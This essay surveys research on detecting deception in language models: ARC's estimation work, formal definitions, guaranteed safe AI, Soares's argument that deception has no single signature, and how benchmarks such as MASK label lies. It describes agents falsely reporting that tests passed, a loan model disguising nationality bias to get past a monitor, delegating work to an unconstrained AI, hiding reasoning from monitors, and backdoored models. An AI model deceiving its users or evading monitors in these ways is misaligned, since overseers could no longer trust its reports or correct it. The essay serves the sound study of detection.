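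ARC's central conjecture is that good enough explanations always exist. Averaging a network's output over N random inputs gives an expected squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of the output. The matching sampling principle holds that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network itself, that lets an algorithm match or beat this error with a similar amount of computation. The algorithm has to do this on average over many questions about the network, because an explanation could simply contain the answer to a single question.

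The algorithm also isn't allowed to assume that a network's untested behaviour resembles its tested behaviour. If a network gives a good answer on 100 inputs and nothing in its structure explains why, it gets credit for only those 100. This makes the approach attractive for catching a model that behaves well only in tests. The explanation is meant for a computer program, and people may find it as hard to read as the network.

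### Where the programme stood in 2026

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) clearest result so far is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, with randomly chosen weights. The algorithm estimates a network's average output without running it on any input. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, if the network is wide enough, the method needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling to reach the same accuracy, where n is the number of units in a layer.

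In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best algorithms sometimes matched sampling's accuracy using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. In some cases they also estimated the probability of events 100 times too rare for sampling to measure, to within 30%. They often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had seriously optimised them for the hardware.

This is progress on estimating rare behaviour, but it is still far from detecting lies, partly because a random network has no beliefs to misreport. The algorithms also depend on the weights being random, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects extending them to trained networks to be much harder. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* announces at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms, which are also for random networks.

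The idea of flagging unusual reasons has made less progress. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that work on it is mostly on hold. Theory also shows that no efficient method can find some kinds of planted behaviour by examining only the finished network. ARC hopes to get around this by watching training and recording each piece of structure as it appears in the weights, but the researcher says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to do this.

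Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, which for a neural network means training the network. He gives the second bet less than even odds, and puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

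He also estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. So he regards worst-case research as a backup for a minority of possible futures, and calls much of the more practical work great. A person can support preparing for the worst case without believing that a detector is useless until it can handle it.

### A definition that a proof could use

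Ward and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, proposed the kind of exact definition that a proof would start from. It applies to agents in games and draws on philosophical work on lying and deceiving. Let S be the possible deceiver, T the target, φ a proposition, and D_T the target's decision. Write B_S(φ) for "S believes φ". S deceives T about φ if

1. S intentionally causes D_T,
2. B_T(φ) and φ is false,
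3. not B_S(φ).

Under this definition, S deceives T if S deliberately influences what T does and T has a false belief that S doesn't share. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) points out that true statements and omissions, as well as lies, can satisfy the definition.

Belief and intention are defined in terms of behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is what makes its policy worth choosing, meaning that it would be willing to switch to another policy if the outcome were going to happen anyway.

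*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates this with a military game. S knows whether it is strong or weak. It defends or retreats, and then T decides whether to attack. T attacks only if S retreats. Suppose, for illustration, that S is weak 10% of the time, gains 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak, and loses 5 points if T attacks.

| S's policy | Average score as the game stands | Average score if T will never attack |
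|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Defend if strong, retreat if weak | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (1 − 5) = 0.5 | 1.0 |

S does best by always defending. If it knew that T wouldn't attack either way, it would switch to the honest policy, so it defends in order to prevent an attack. This satisfies the first clause. Let φ be "S is strong". When S is weak, φ is false, but T acts as though it were true and would have attacked if it had known that S was weak, which satisfies the second clause. S would defend whether it was strong or weak, so its behaviour doesn't show a belief that it is strong. This satisfies the third clause, so S has deceived T.

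### What the definition leaves out

The example also shows a problem with the definition. S knows that it is weak, but because it always defends, its behaviour in the game doesn't show that belief either. The definition still applies because its third clause requires only that S not believe φ, so it also covers someone who tries to persuade others of a claim without caring whether it is true, which isn't lying in the usual sense.

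The definition also leaves out failed attempts. If an agent reports that its code works, but the user checks and finds that it doesn't, the user never believes the report, so the second clause isn't satisfied. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) instead defines deception by language models as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. This definition suits a detector better, because the people most likely to use one are auditors who don't take the model's word. Philosophers also disagree about the conditions for deception. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) notes that some exclude unintentional deception, while others allow deception even when the deceiver doesn't believe the claim is false.

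Applying the definition to a language model requires a way to identify the model's beliefs from its behaviour. Smith and colleagues point out that changing the context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. They also mention the view that a real belief requires some internal structure that represents the proposition, in which case behavioural evidence alone could not settle whether a model believes something.

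*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes the related objection that broad behavioural definitions don't separate a misconception that a model repeats from its training data from a falsehood that it chooses for its effect on the listener. Ward's intention clause separates these cases in principle. In the military game, one can calculate what S would do if T were certain not to attack. But a language model has no list of alternative policies or table of scores, so somebody would have to supply both before a proof could begin.

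The functional definition in *AI Deception* avoids part of this problem, but a proof based on it would need a mathematical model of what the receiver believes and does.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to prove that an AI system's actions are safe without settling whether the system is sincere. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out this approach, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a probability, such as a less than one-in-a-million chance of an unacceptable outcome.

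In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) emphasise that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A powerful, untrusted AI could write a program together with a proof that the program is safe, and a small, simple checker could verify the proof. The AI's honesty wouldn't matter, because a false proof would fail the check.

This could work quite well for some kinds of deception. One example is the agent that claimed to have verified an equation without computing it. Its developers could build a system that attaches the label "verified" only after a separate program has redone the calculation. Nobody would need to define lying or know what the agent believed. But the guarantee covers only claims that a program can check, so it wouldn't help with a claim like "I have no hidden goals" or with misleading omissions.

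Critics doubt that the approach extends much further. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs give guarantees about systems of symbols, and that these guarantees don't carry over to the physical world because it is too complicated to model and its current state is too hard to measure. If the world model leaves out persuasion, an AI could persuade an engineer to disable a safeguard without violating any theorem. Supporters can reply that an imperfect world model can at least be inspected, and that a modest guarantee about a narrow task is better than none. That seems right for tasks such as checking code, but the deception people fear most involves human beliefs, which are among the hardest things to model.

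### What Rice's theorem rules out

A more sweeping objection is that Rice's theorem, published in 1953, makes proof impossible in principle. Under the theorem, if some programs have a property that depends only on what they compute, and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

For example, no procedure can always tell whether a program will ever print "All tests passed". If one could, it could also tell whether any given program P eventually finishes. We could apply it to a new program that runs P with its output suppressed and then prints that sentence, because the new program prints the sentence if and only if P finishes. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can tell whether a program finishes for all programs.

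The theorem doesn't rule out proving something about a particular program, or writing programs in a form that makes proofs easy. It also allows a checker that approves only the programs it can prove safe. Such a checker would never approve an unsafe program, but it would reject some safe ones.

The theorem also does not apply directly to a network of fixed size whose prompts and answers are limited in length. Such a network has a finite number of possible inputs and always finishes, so in principle someone could try them all. In practice, this would take too much computation, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of just ten tokens. An agent with unlimited memory and running time is more like the programs in the theorem, but limiting both makes the problem finite again.

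Even testing a model on every possible prompt wouldn't necessarily identify its lies. Two models could give the same answer to every prompt, including the same false statement about a drug. If the first has learned the wrong fact and the second represents the right one internally, only the second is lying. A proof about outputs could guarantee that a model never makes the false statement, but it couldn't tell these two models apart.

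## The view that deception has no single signature

A detector that reads a model's internals must distinguish lies from honest mistakes, including kinds of lies it wasn't trained on. This requires lies about drugs, test results and hidden goals to leave similar enough traces that a detector trained on some can recognise the rest. Some researchers doubt that they do. In their view, a system's thoughts may together amount to deception even if no single thought is deceptive.

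### Deception as a fact about the situation

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment non-profit, argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023, posted under the username So8res) that deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts. He was responding to researchers at large AI companies who seemed to think that simply training an AI not to deceive had a decent chance of working.

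Soares accepts two familiar objections to that plan. Developers may be unable to recognise the beginnings of a deceptive thought, in which case they can only punish deception that shows in the output. And if they punish the thoughts a tool flags, the model may learn to think in ways the tool can't read. He also worries that the plan could fail even without these problems.

He argues that an AI usually deceives someone because doing so would help it reach its goal. That deception would help is a fact about the situation, and it stays true however the AI works inside. Meanwhile, developers are building systems that are good at discovering useful facts and acting on them.

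Suppose an agent's code has failed its tests, and the agent chooses whichever report is more likely to get its work approved. With an honest report, the work is approved 20% of the time. With a false report of success, it is approved 90% of the time if the user doesn't rerun the tests, and never if the user does. If c is the chance of a rerun, the false report gets the work approved with probability 0.9 × (1 − c).

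| Chance of a rerun | Approval after a false report | Approval after an honest report | Report the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 20% | False |
| 50% | 45% | 20% | False |
| 90% | 9% | 20% | Honest |

The agent lies whenever the chance of a rerun is below about 78%. No part of it is specifically for lying, even though it looks like a careful liar from the outside. It would use the same calculation to choose between two honest reports.

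Even if developers punished the agent for thinking about fooling the user until such thoughts stopped, the false report would still be the better way to get approval, and a capable system has many ways of discovering that. It can simplify a problem, look at it from another angle, or restate it in abstract terms, solve it there and translate the answer back. These habits are useful on many innocent problems, but Soares argues that together they can produce a plan that works by misleading people, even though no single step resembles the thoughts that training suppressed.

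Extending the detector to abstract reasoning might do more harm than good, because the same reasoning is harmless when the AI is playing a strategy game or routing network traffic. Losing the ability to combine useful ideas in new ways would severely limit a system, while losing the ability to think openly about deceiving people would matter little.

The clearest example is delegation. An AI that finds a task too hard might write another AI to do it, and leave out whatever keeps the first AI from deceiving. This omission isn't a deceptive thought, so a detector that looks for such thoughts would not detect it.

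The argument also casts doubt on testing weaker models first. An AI can develop each habit gradually on honest tasks, then quite suddenly combine them in a deceptive way, so a lack of deception early on is weak evidence about later behaviour. This is one way methods could stop working too late for anyone to study the failure, as Alfour fears. The argument doesn't show that the change would come too late, and Soares calls his own detailed illustration fanciful. He expects real systems to have different loopholes that are equally hard to foresee.

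He doesn't think the problem is impossible. One solution is to ensure that deception doesn't help the AI. In the example, a user who reran the tests 80% of the time would make honesty the better policy, although this wouldn't work for claims that nobody can check. The other solution is to understand an AI's thinking well enough to notice when harmless habits are combining in a harmful way. He thinks this requires far more mastery than people who propose penalising deception seem to expect.

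### Replies to Soares

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes replied that the AI in Soares's illustration was bound to fail because it applied its intelligence only to solving the task and not to being honest. He argued that an AI that also wanted to be honest, and still wanted this on reflection, would look for subtle ways its plans might mislead people and use its ability to find loopholes to help close them.

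One objection is that an AI with two conflicting goals will get rid of whichever goal is in the way. Byrnes's counterexample is an agent that tries to maximise log A + log B, where A could be progress on the task and B honesty. If the agent divides one unit of effort between them, an even split scores log 0.5 + log 0.5 = −1.39 in natural logarithms. A 90/10 split scores −2.41, and the score falls without limit as the share for honesty approaches zero, so this agent has no reason to abandon either goal.

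This shows that an agent can have two stable goals, but not that training would produce such an agent. Byrnes pointed out that punishing an AI for deception looks the same as punishing it for getting caught. Another commenter expected an AI to treat a trained aversion to deception as an obstacle to get around. Even if developers built an honest AI, they would still want an independent way to confirm its honesty.

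One commenter instead proposed a classifier that judges whole plans, including plans for getting around the classifier. It would restate each plan in several ways and check every version for deception. The commenter compared this to a business whose owners refuse to break certain rules. Someone proposes letting a search procedure choose the company's actions and hiring contractors to carry them out. A colleague objects that this looks like a way around the rules, unless they also check what the contractors will have to do. The colleague can see the problem without having met this trick before.

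Critics replied that the same search that learns biology also finds deceptive strategies. A classifier strict enough to block every route to deception would also block a lot of ordinary reasoning about people, while a looser one would leave some routes open. This is a serious problem for a filter inside the AI. It seems less serious for an external detector that only passes suspicious plans to a person, because the AI's other reasoning can continue.

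Another commenter suggested feeding the AI's finished plan back into the AI and checking its internals to see whether it recognises the plan as deceptive. This could catch a deceptive plan however the AI arrived at it. The commenter acknowledged that the AI might learn to write deceptive plans that it would not recognise as deceptive when reading them back, and thought this would be hard to prevent.

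Deception is also a relation between a system and a person, so one can judge it by its effects. A commenter who made this point thought an AI could use ordinary planning to avoid deceiving people, as it would to avoid any other bad consequence. Similarly, a detector could predict what the user will believe after reading a report and check whether that belief is true. In the example, the user will believe the tests passed, but the log shows they failed.

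Judging effects can catch even cases that involve no lie. Suppose a program in a negotiation game always states its current plan truthfully, but makes a new plan every turn. An ally who relies on its promises will sometimes be betrayed. Reading the program's internals while it wrote a promise would reveal nothing wrong, but comparing what the ally expected with what happened would reveal the problem. However, the detector has to know what is true, and in the hardest cases, such as the vault with the perfect fake diamond, only the AI knows.

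Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center said that people who want to make AI non-deceptive mostly hope to train it to report its internals faithfully, rather than simply penalise deception. Soares answered that an AI might understand its own internals and still not care about reporting them. He expected shallow training in honest reporting to break down as the AI became more capable. But he thought that a solution to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) that worked even in the worst case would teach researchers something about the problem.

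### Whether honesty is a natural target

Much of this disagreement is about whether deception is a natural category. One commenter argued that "avoid deception" is a less natural target than an engineering goal such as "invent nanotechnology". An engineering goal specifies a result but not how to reach it, while honesty rules out many different kinds of actions, whatever method is used.

This matters, the argument goes, because many different categories can fit the same labels. Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe each situation, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of situation. A category can include or exclude each kind, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, possible categories. Even if a trainer correctly labels 1,000 of the kinds, 2²⁴ (nearly 17 million) categories still fit all the labels. The learner's choice among them depends on what is simple for it. If deception isn't, it will probably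 learn another category that fits the labels.

Another commenter objected that this reasoning would rule out machine learning altogether, since language models can write poetry even though nobody has a good definition of it. The first commenter replied that poetry is different for two reasons. Models learned it as part of the more general task of predicting text, and mistakes about it are harmless, such as a disagreement between two systems over whether some unmetered prose is a poem. A system with a slightly wrong idea of deception could do damage in the cases it gets wrong. They compared poetry to a compact shape that fits inside a sphere, and deception to a shape with long spikes, which a sphere can miss even if it contains most of the shape's volume.

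The point about predicting text seems to support the opposing view, since language models also learn about deception from text. The commenter accepted that a system trained on descriptions of deception could produce good examples of it. The point about borderline cases is stronger, because a system that keeps searching for plans that training hasn't ruled out is much more likely to reach one of these cases than a system that lies more or less by accident.

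### Intentions and algorithms

Angelou and Smith (2025) give a more general reason for doubt in *A problem to solve before building a Deception Detector*, an essay that Smith and colleagues cite. Their argument concerns two ways of describing the same system. An intentional description predicts what the system will do from its beliefs and goals, as in "the agent wants approval and thinks nobody will rerun the tests". The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. An algorithmic description explains how the system computes its output, for example by tracing how numbers in one layer of a network affect the next.

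The term "strategic deception" describes a model in terms of intentions, but a probe measures the model's activations. Anyone who wants to detect deception by understanding a model's algorithms therefore needs to know how intentions relate to activations.

Researchers have found a direction in some models' activations that reliably triggers a refusal to answer, so "the model has decided to refuse" corresponds to a quantity they can measure. Deception might also correspond to a single measurable quantity, but Angelou and Smith describe several other possibilities. It might consist of many simpler states in a complicated arrangement. A model might also represent the same fact in several ways depending on how someone phrases the question, so a probe that finds one representation could miss the others.

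The most difficult possibility is that nothing inside the system corresponds to deception. In the Game of Life, a mathematical model, each cell on a grid turns on or off according to a simple rule about its neighbours. Patterns called gliders travel across the grid, although they aren't part of the rule. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made a similar point about a visitor who sees every part of a university campus and then asks where the university is. The visitor's mistake is to look for another building, when the university is the way those parts are organised. Looking for deception in one place in a network could be the same kind of mistake.

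Angelou and Smith suggest studying the abilities that strategic deception requires. A model has to represent the world, itself and its user, and pursue a goal over time. If someone is reading its reasoning, it also has to hide some of that reasoning. These abilities may be easier to find than deception itself, but most of them have honest uses. A tutor, for instance, needs to know what a student wrongly believes. Finding all the abilities in a model would therefore show only that it could deceive someone.

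A reader replied that a detector can be useful without a general theory of how intentions relate to algorithms. Several papers had already found cases in which a model's internals indicated one belief while the model said something else. In one, the model evaluated whether a statement was true separately from deciding whether to lie about it. Smith said they didn't disagree much. He allowed that a trained probe might not need a general theory, but objected to assuming that every important mental state has a convenient direction in the network.

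He also pointed out that a detector of known lies would miss some strategic deception. Someone can say whatever the listener wants to hear without knowing or caring whether it is true, which leaves no contradiction between belief and statement to detect. The reader's reply still seems right for ordinary lies, where even an incomplete signal can justify a closer look. But it gives less reason to conclude that a model is honest when the detector finds nothing.

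### Four cases of internal structure

Leaving aside the difficulty of labelling examples, Smith and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect a deception detector to work beyond its training examples unless some consistent mechanism inside the model accompanies deception. Similarly, interrogating people works, to the extent that it does, because liars are more likely to be stressed. The paper describes four cases that differ in what a detector could find.

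The model may state its intention in its chain of thought. Smith and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models at the time mostly did this when they deceived strategically, since they struggled to carry out complicated plans without writing them down. A monitor can look for a sentence such as "I'll say the tests passed so that the user approves the work" without access to the model's internals. This monitoring stops working if models become able to plan silently or disguise their reasoning. It also misses false reports that a model makes without first planning them in writing, such as some of those GPT-5.6 Sol made on tasks with broken tools.

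Deception would be easiest to detect from a model's internals if a single feature were active whenever the model lied or deceived. A probe could learn this feature from one set of lies and recognise it in others, whether the feature helped cause the deception or was only a by-product. A feature that separates true statements from false ones would also be useful, but it would respond to false claims in a user's message too, so the detector would need to check that the model itself was asserting the claim.

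Researchers could test whether a feature helps cause lying by suppressing it. If the model then stops lying, the feature probably plays a causal role. If the model still lies, the feature may be a by-product, and a later model could lie without it. Smith and colleagues don't assume that any shared feature exists. They expect simpler kinds of deception, such as trained reflexes, to use separate mechanisms. A probe that detected strategic deception perfectly might therefore miss reflexive lies, and vice versa.

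The opposite extreme is a lookup table, similar to one in a thought experiment that the philosopher Ned Block published in 1981. The program stores a reply to every input and finds it using a hash, a scrambled code calculated from the input. Some of the stored replies are lies. A sufficiently flexible classifier could memorise the codes for 100 lies and 100 true replies, but on new codes it would do no better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.5, because the codes for lies have nothing in common. A detector could only identify false replies by comparing them with the right answers, which would reveal nothing about intentions.

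No real language model is a complete lookup table. Storing every possible output of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, for every possible input would take far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. But a model could work like one on a limited set of questions, for example if training made it memorise particular false answers. A probe trained on some of those answers might not recognise the rest.

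The chess example is a more realistic version of the problem. In a discovered attack, a player moves one piece out of the way so that the piece behind it attacks something. A chess program can find such moves by trying sequences of moves, scoring the resulting positions and choosing the best. An opponent may notice that the program often plays discovered attacks and use this to predict its moves. But the program doesn't need to represent the idea of a discovered attack, because each one can come out of a separate search. Someone who could identify the attack from the pieces on the board might look inside the program and find only positions, scores and comparisons, as they would for any other move.

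The agent with the failed tests works in the same way. When it lies, it compares an 81% chance of approval with a 20% chance and picks the higher. It would make the same kind of comparison if the tests had passed and it truthfully reported that. A probe that read only this step would therefore be unable to learn to distinguish lies from truthful reports reliably.

However, other parts of the agent contain useful evidence. The agent has a record that the tests failed, but it reports that they passed. A detector that read both the record and the report could catch the contradiction. Varying the chance of a rerun, as in the test for telling a habit from a tactic, could show whether the agent chose its report for its effect on the user. So a detector might still work without a deception feature, but it would have to relate several pieces of information.

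Smith and colleagues use the example of a chess search to show that behaviour can follow a pattern without a shared internal cause, though they doubt that language models work exactly like one. A model that reasoned in numbers instead of words might resemble such a search more closely, and they are unsure how well probes would generalise in that case.

Comparing a model's statement with its belief also requires the model to have a belief that a detector can find. In the discussion of his essay with Angelou, Smith thought this was easy to imagine for a fixed fact, such as Paris being in France, but much less clear for a judgement, such as whether a particular safeguard is adequate. A model might work that out only when it needs to. If it reports that the safeguard is fine without having done so, a detector has no hidden belief to find.

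## Whether examples of deception can be labelled reliably

To train or test a detector, researchers need transcripts that they know to be deceptive and others that they know to be honest. A transcript shows what a model said, and often whether it was true, but whether it was deceptive depends on what the model believed and was trying to do. This makes deception harder to label than spam, which people can recognise by reading it. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the main obstacle to detecting strategic deception is the lack of examples that researchers can label with confidence. On their view, a detector might already work, but nobody could show that it did.

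### How a benchmark decides that a model lied

The usual method is to find out what a model believes in one conversation and check whether it says something else in another. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies a careful version of this method to 1,500 hand-written scenarios. Each scenario includes a proposition whose value the model can state, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt then gives the model a reason to state the wrong value, such as having to write a press statement that the truth would undermine.

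MASK asks the tested model about the same proposition three times, in neutral terms and in separate conversations. For yes-or-no propositions, it adds two indirect questions. A second language model reads every answer and records the value each one gives, and a program compares the values. If the neutral answers agree, MASK treats them as the tested model's belief.

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | What MASK records |
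|---|---|---|
| Above 5%, every time | Above 5% | Honest, with an accurate belief |
| Above 5%, every time | Not above 5% | A lie |
| Not above 5%, every time | Not above 5% | Honest, with an inaccurate belief |
| Above 5%, every time | "Some people say it was low" | Evasion |
| Sometimes one, sometimes the other | Either | No belief |

The true figure was 11.4%, so the model in the third row is wrong, but MASK doesn't count its answer as a lie. Of ten well-known models of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in the fewest scenarios (27%) and Grok 2 in the most (63%). Later work uses much the same rule. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right.

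The procedure introduces some errors of its own. Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand, following the same rules, and agreed with the automatic result in 86.4% of them. Their definition of lying also requires an intention to make someone believe the false statement, but they rely on the scenarios to imply this intention and don't test for it.

Another weakness is that MASK checks only one proposition per scenario. In one scenario, a model acts as an assistant to a church whose staff know about a rodent infestation. When a visitor asks, the model admits that the staff know, but invents reassurances that the rodents stay well away from the sanctuary and that a pest control company is dealing with them. MASK recorded no lie because the proposition was only about what the staff knew. Smith and colleagues had a language model judge whole transcripts instead, and it often disagreed with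 MASK. When they read the disputed cases, they frequently agreed with the language model. MASK also counts lies of omission as evasion, according to a post announcing *The MASK Benchmark*.

These errors matter more for a detector, which needs the label on each transcript to be right, than for MASK's original purpose of comparing how often different models lie. The differences between models should still show up despite the errors.

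### Reflex or strategy

A single transcript can't show whether a deception was a tactic or a habit. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers had trained to handle loan applications. One copy of the model summarised each application, and a second copy read the summary and made the decision. Those researchers deliberately rewarded the pair for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which got past the monitor and still influenced the decision.

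The model may have been planning to hide information from the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some applicants without being aware of why this earned a reward. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, because the training task was so narrow, but they say it would take further investigation to tell. One test would be to tell the model that the monitor is off. If it had been hiding something, it might then mention nationality openly, whereas a habit would probably continue unchanged.

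The same doubt applies to models that researchers have trained to misbehave whenever a trigger phrase appears. These models can produce transcripts of misbehaviour on demand, but later work suggests they may be carrying out a conditioned reflex.

### Acting a part

Researchers have often found it hard to make models lie in their default role as a helpful assistant, so they put the models in a story. In one popular test, the prompt casts the model as Alpha, a trading bot that receives an inside tip, can trade on it against company policy, and then has to tell its boss whether it had inside information. If the model denies having the information, it deceives the boss in the story, but the boss doesn't exist and the model may know that.

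One MASK scenario casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. After a breach, the president asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a scene in which it snapped to attention, kept a calm face and assured the president that the documents were safe. MASK would label this as dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), even though writing lines for a lying character, as a novelist does, isn't lying to anyone.

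In this group of scenarios, the prompt supplies the fact. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that MASK therefore includes no neutral questions about it. The label depends on the assumption that the model believes the prompt.

Smith and colleagues tested that assumption by asking several of Google's models how likely each MASK prompt was to appear in real use, and asking the same about prompts written by real developers. Every model except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than the real ones. Since a question about realism might itself make a model suspicious, the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person who would write each prompt. It often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer for MASK prompts, but rarely for the real ones.

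This shows that the models can recognise an artificial scenario when asked to think about it. They may not have been thinking about it when they gave the false answer, although the stage directions in Gemini's reply suggest that they sometimes were.

A model may also say something false because it is trying to obey an awkward instruction. In an early version of one test in Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and lying transcripts, the prompt said that a correct answer to a biology question would help the user make a bioweapon, and demanded a single letter as the reply. Gemma 3 27B frequently gave a wrong letter, which on its own looks like a lie told to prevent harm, but then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. It was probably not trying to fool the user, though a less capable model might try to deceive and be unable to avoid admitting it. Liars' Bench now uses a revised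 version of the test.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, deal with roleplay by definition. They take a model's belief to be whatever it says consistently as the default assistant when it has no incentive to lie, and check this by sampling five answers to each question. Anything that contradicts this belief counts as a lie, even if the model is playing a flat-earther at the user's request. They justify this on practical grounds, since users see the same false content whatever the model's reason for producing it. The definition makes labels much easier to check, but a detector trained on them learns to spot departures from what the default assistant would say, and many of these involve no attempt to mislead.

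One reader of Smith and colleagues' paper doubted that the distinction between acting and meaning it applies to language models. A human actor has a real personality to return to, but a model that has only learned to predict text can simulate many characters, and it is unclear whether further training makes one of them its real personality. The reader thought safety depends on whether the model would drop a deceptive role by itself once the stakes became real, but this is hard to test without creating real stakes.

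### When the prompt changes the belief

Comparing two conversations works only if the model believes the same thing in both. Smith and colleagues tested this with a prompt telling Gemini that it was Qwen, Alibaba's language model. Without the prompt, Gemini says that Google made it. So if researchers compared the two conversations as MASK does, they would label "I am Qwen" as a lie, even if the prompt had made Gemini believe it.

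The researchers then told Gemini that it could stop roleplaying and asked it to describe itself. This almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again after a MASK prompt, but usually didn't work after the Qwen prompt. Gemini gave up the claim only after long questioning with convincing evidence, or after contrived prompts like the ones people use to get around a model's safety training.

Gemini probably wasn't just obeying its system prompt when it said "I am Qwen". "Pretend you are Qwen" is also an instruction, and Gemini dropped that role when told it could, as it did with the roles of fictional characters and political figures. Smith and colleagues conclude that a plausible prompt can change what a model believes about itself, in which case Gemini's claim to be Qwen was an honest mistake.

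The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model that consistently kept up a lie would also stick to it under questioning. Asking a model what it believes in several ways works well when it has no reason to lie. When it does, researchers have to infer its belief from what it says elsewhere, and the Qwen experiment suggests that this inference can fail. MASK tries to reduce the risk by avoiding prompts that claim new evidence for a false statement, but a prompt can change a model's belief without offering evidence.

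### What it takes to attribute a belief

Smith and colleagues adopt Dennett's intentional stance, under which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps people predict what it does. Someone who knows two of the three things, an agent's beliefs, its desires and its actions, can often work out the third. For example, if a hungry dog walks past an unattended plate of meat, it probably hasn't noticed the meat.

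This works for animals because their main desires are fairly obvious. Researchers are unsure about both the desires and the beliefs of a language model. Suppose a model reports that some code passed its tests when it didn't. The model might believe that the tests failed and want approval, or believe that they passed and want to be accurate. It might also believe that the exercise is fiction and want to write a fitting next line. Researchers can't tell from the false report alone which explanation is right.

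The problem is worse for chat models, because they only talk. If an engineer says that a bridge is safe but refuses to cross it, the refusal is good evidence of what the engineer thinks. If a chat model contradicts itself across two conversations, there may be no action to show which statement it believes. Agents provide more evidence because they also act. For example, an agent that reports success and then goes back to fix the same bug without saying so has acted as if it believed the tests had failed.

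Philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raised related objections in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024). They rejected arguments that language models can't have beliefs and treated whether they do as an empirical question, but they doubted the methods for measuring beliefs. A probe trained on sentences labelled true or false can learn any feature that fits the labels, such as whether most people would say the sentence is true, which may not match what the model believes. They also found that two published methods failed to generalise in basic ways, for example from plain statements to negated ones.

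von Klinski and colleagues have since found a clear case of a probe learning the wrong feature. They gave a model simple sums and told it to put the answer in square brackets. They then paired a correct answer in the wrong kind of brackets with a wrong answer in the right kind. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes they tested tended to rate the wrong answer as the more truthful. The probes had apparently learned to recognise compliance with instructions, which went along with truth in their training data. So even when every label is correct, the examples may not show what the labels are supposed to mean.

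### Five ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds. They think the approaches are valuable but that none of them fully solves the problem.

Researchers could ignore intent and look only for lies, meaning statements the model knows are false. Lies are easier to produce than strategic deception, and a model that lies strategically has to be able to tell them. An investigator could also ask a model follow-up questions and apply the detector to its answers. But labelling lies raises the same three problems. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger may know that its answers are wrong, or may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. It is unclear whether lines in a story count as false. And researchers still have to show that the model believes a statement is false in the same conversation where it makes that statement.

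Labels are clearer when a model writes out its intention to deceive in its chain of thought. However, researchers who rely on these statements will label any deception without one as honest. They then can't tell whether a detector has learned to detect deception or only sentences about deception, since every example labelled deceptive contains such sentences. They would also lose this source of labels if models learned to plan deception without writing it out.

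Another idea is to give the model a belief by fine-tuning it. In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers generate many documents from an imaginary world where some claim is true, and train the model on them. If this worked reliably, they would know what the model believed without having to ask. In practice it works for only some claims, and tends to fail for implausible ones, so researchers still have to check whether the model has adopted the belief, using the same tests they would use on any other model. Training the model to hide the belief makes this check harder. A partial solution is to choose beliefs that affect behaviour in other ways. For example, a model that believes its user is a woman may give different health advice while denying that it knows the user's gender.

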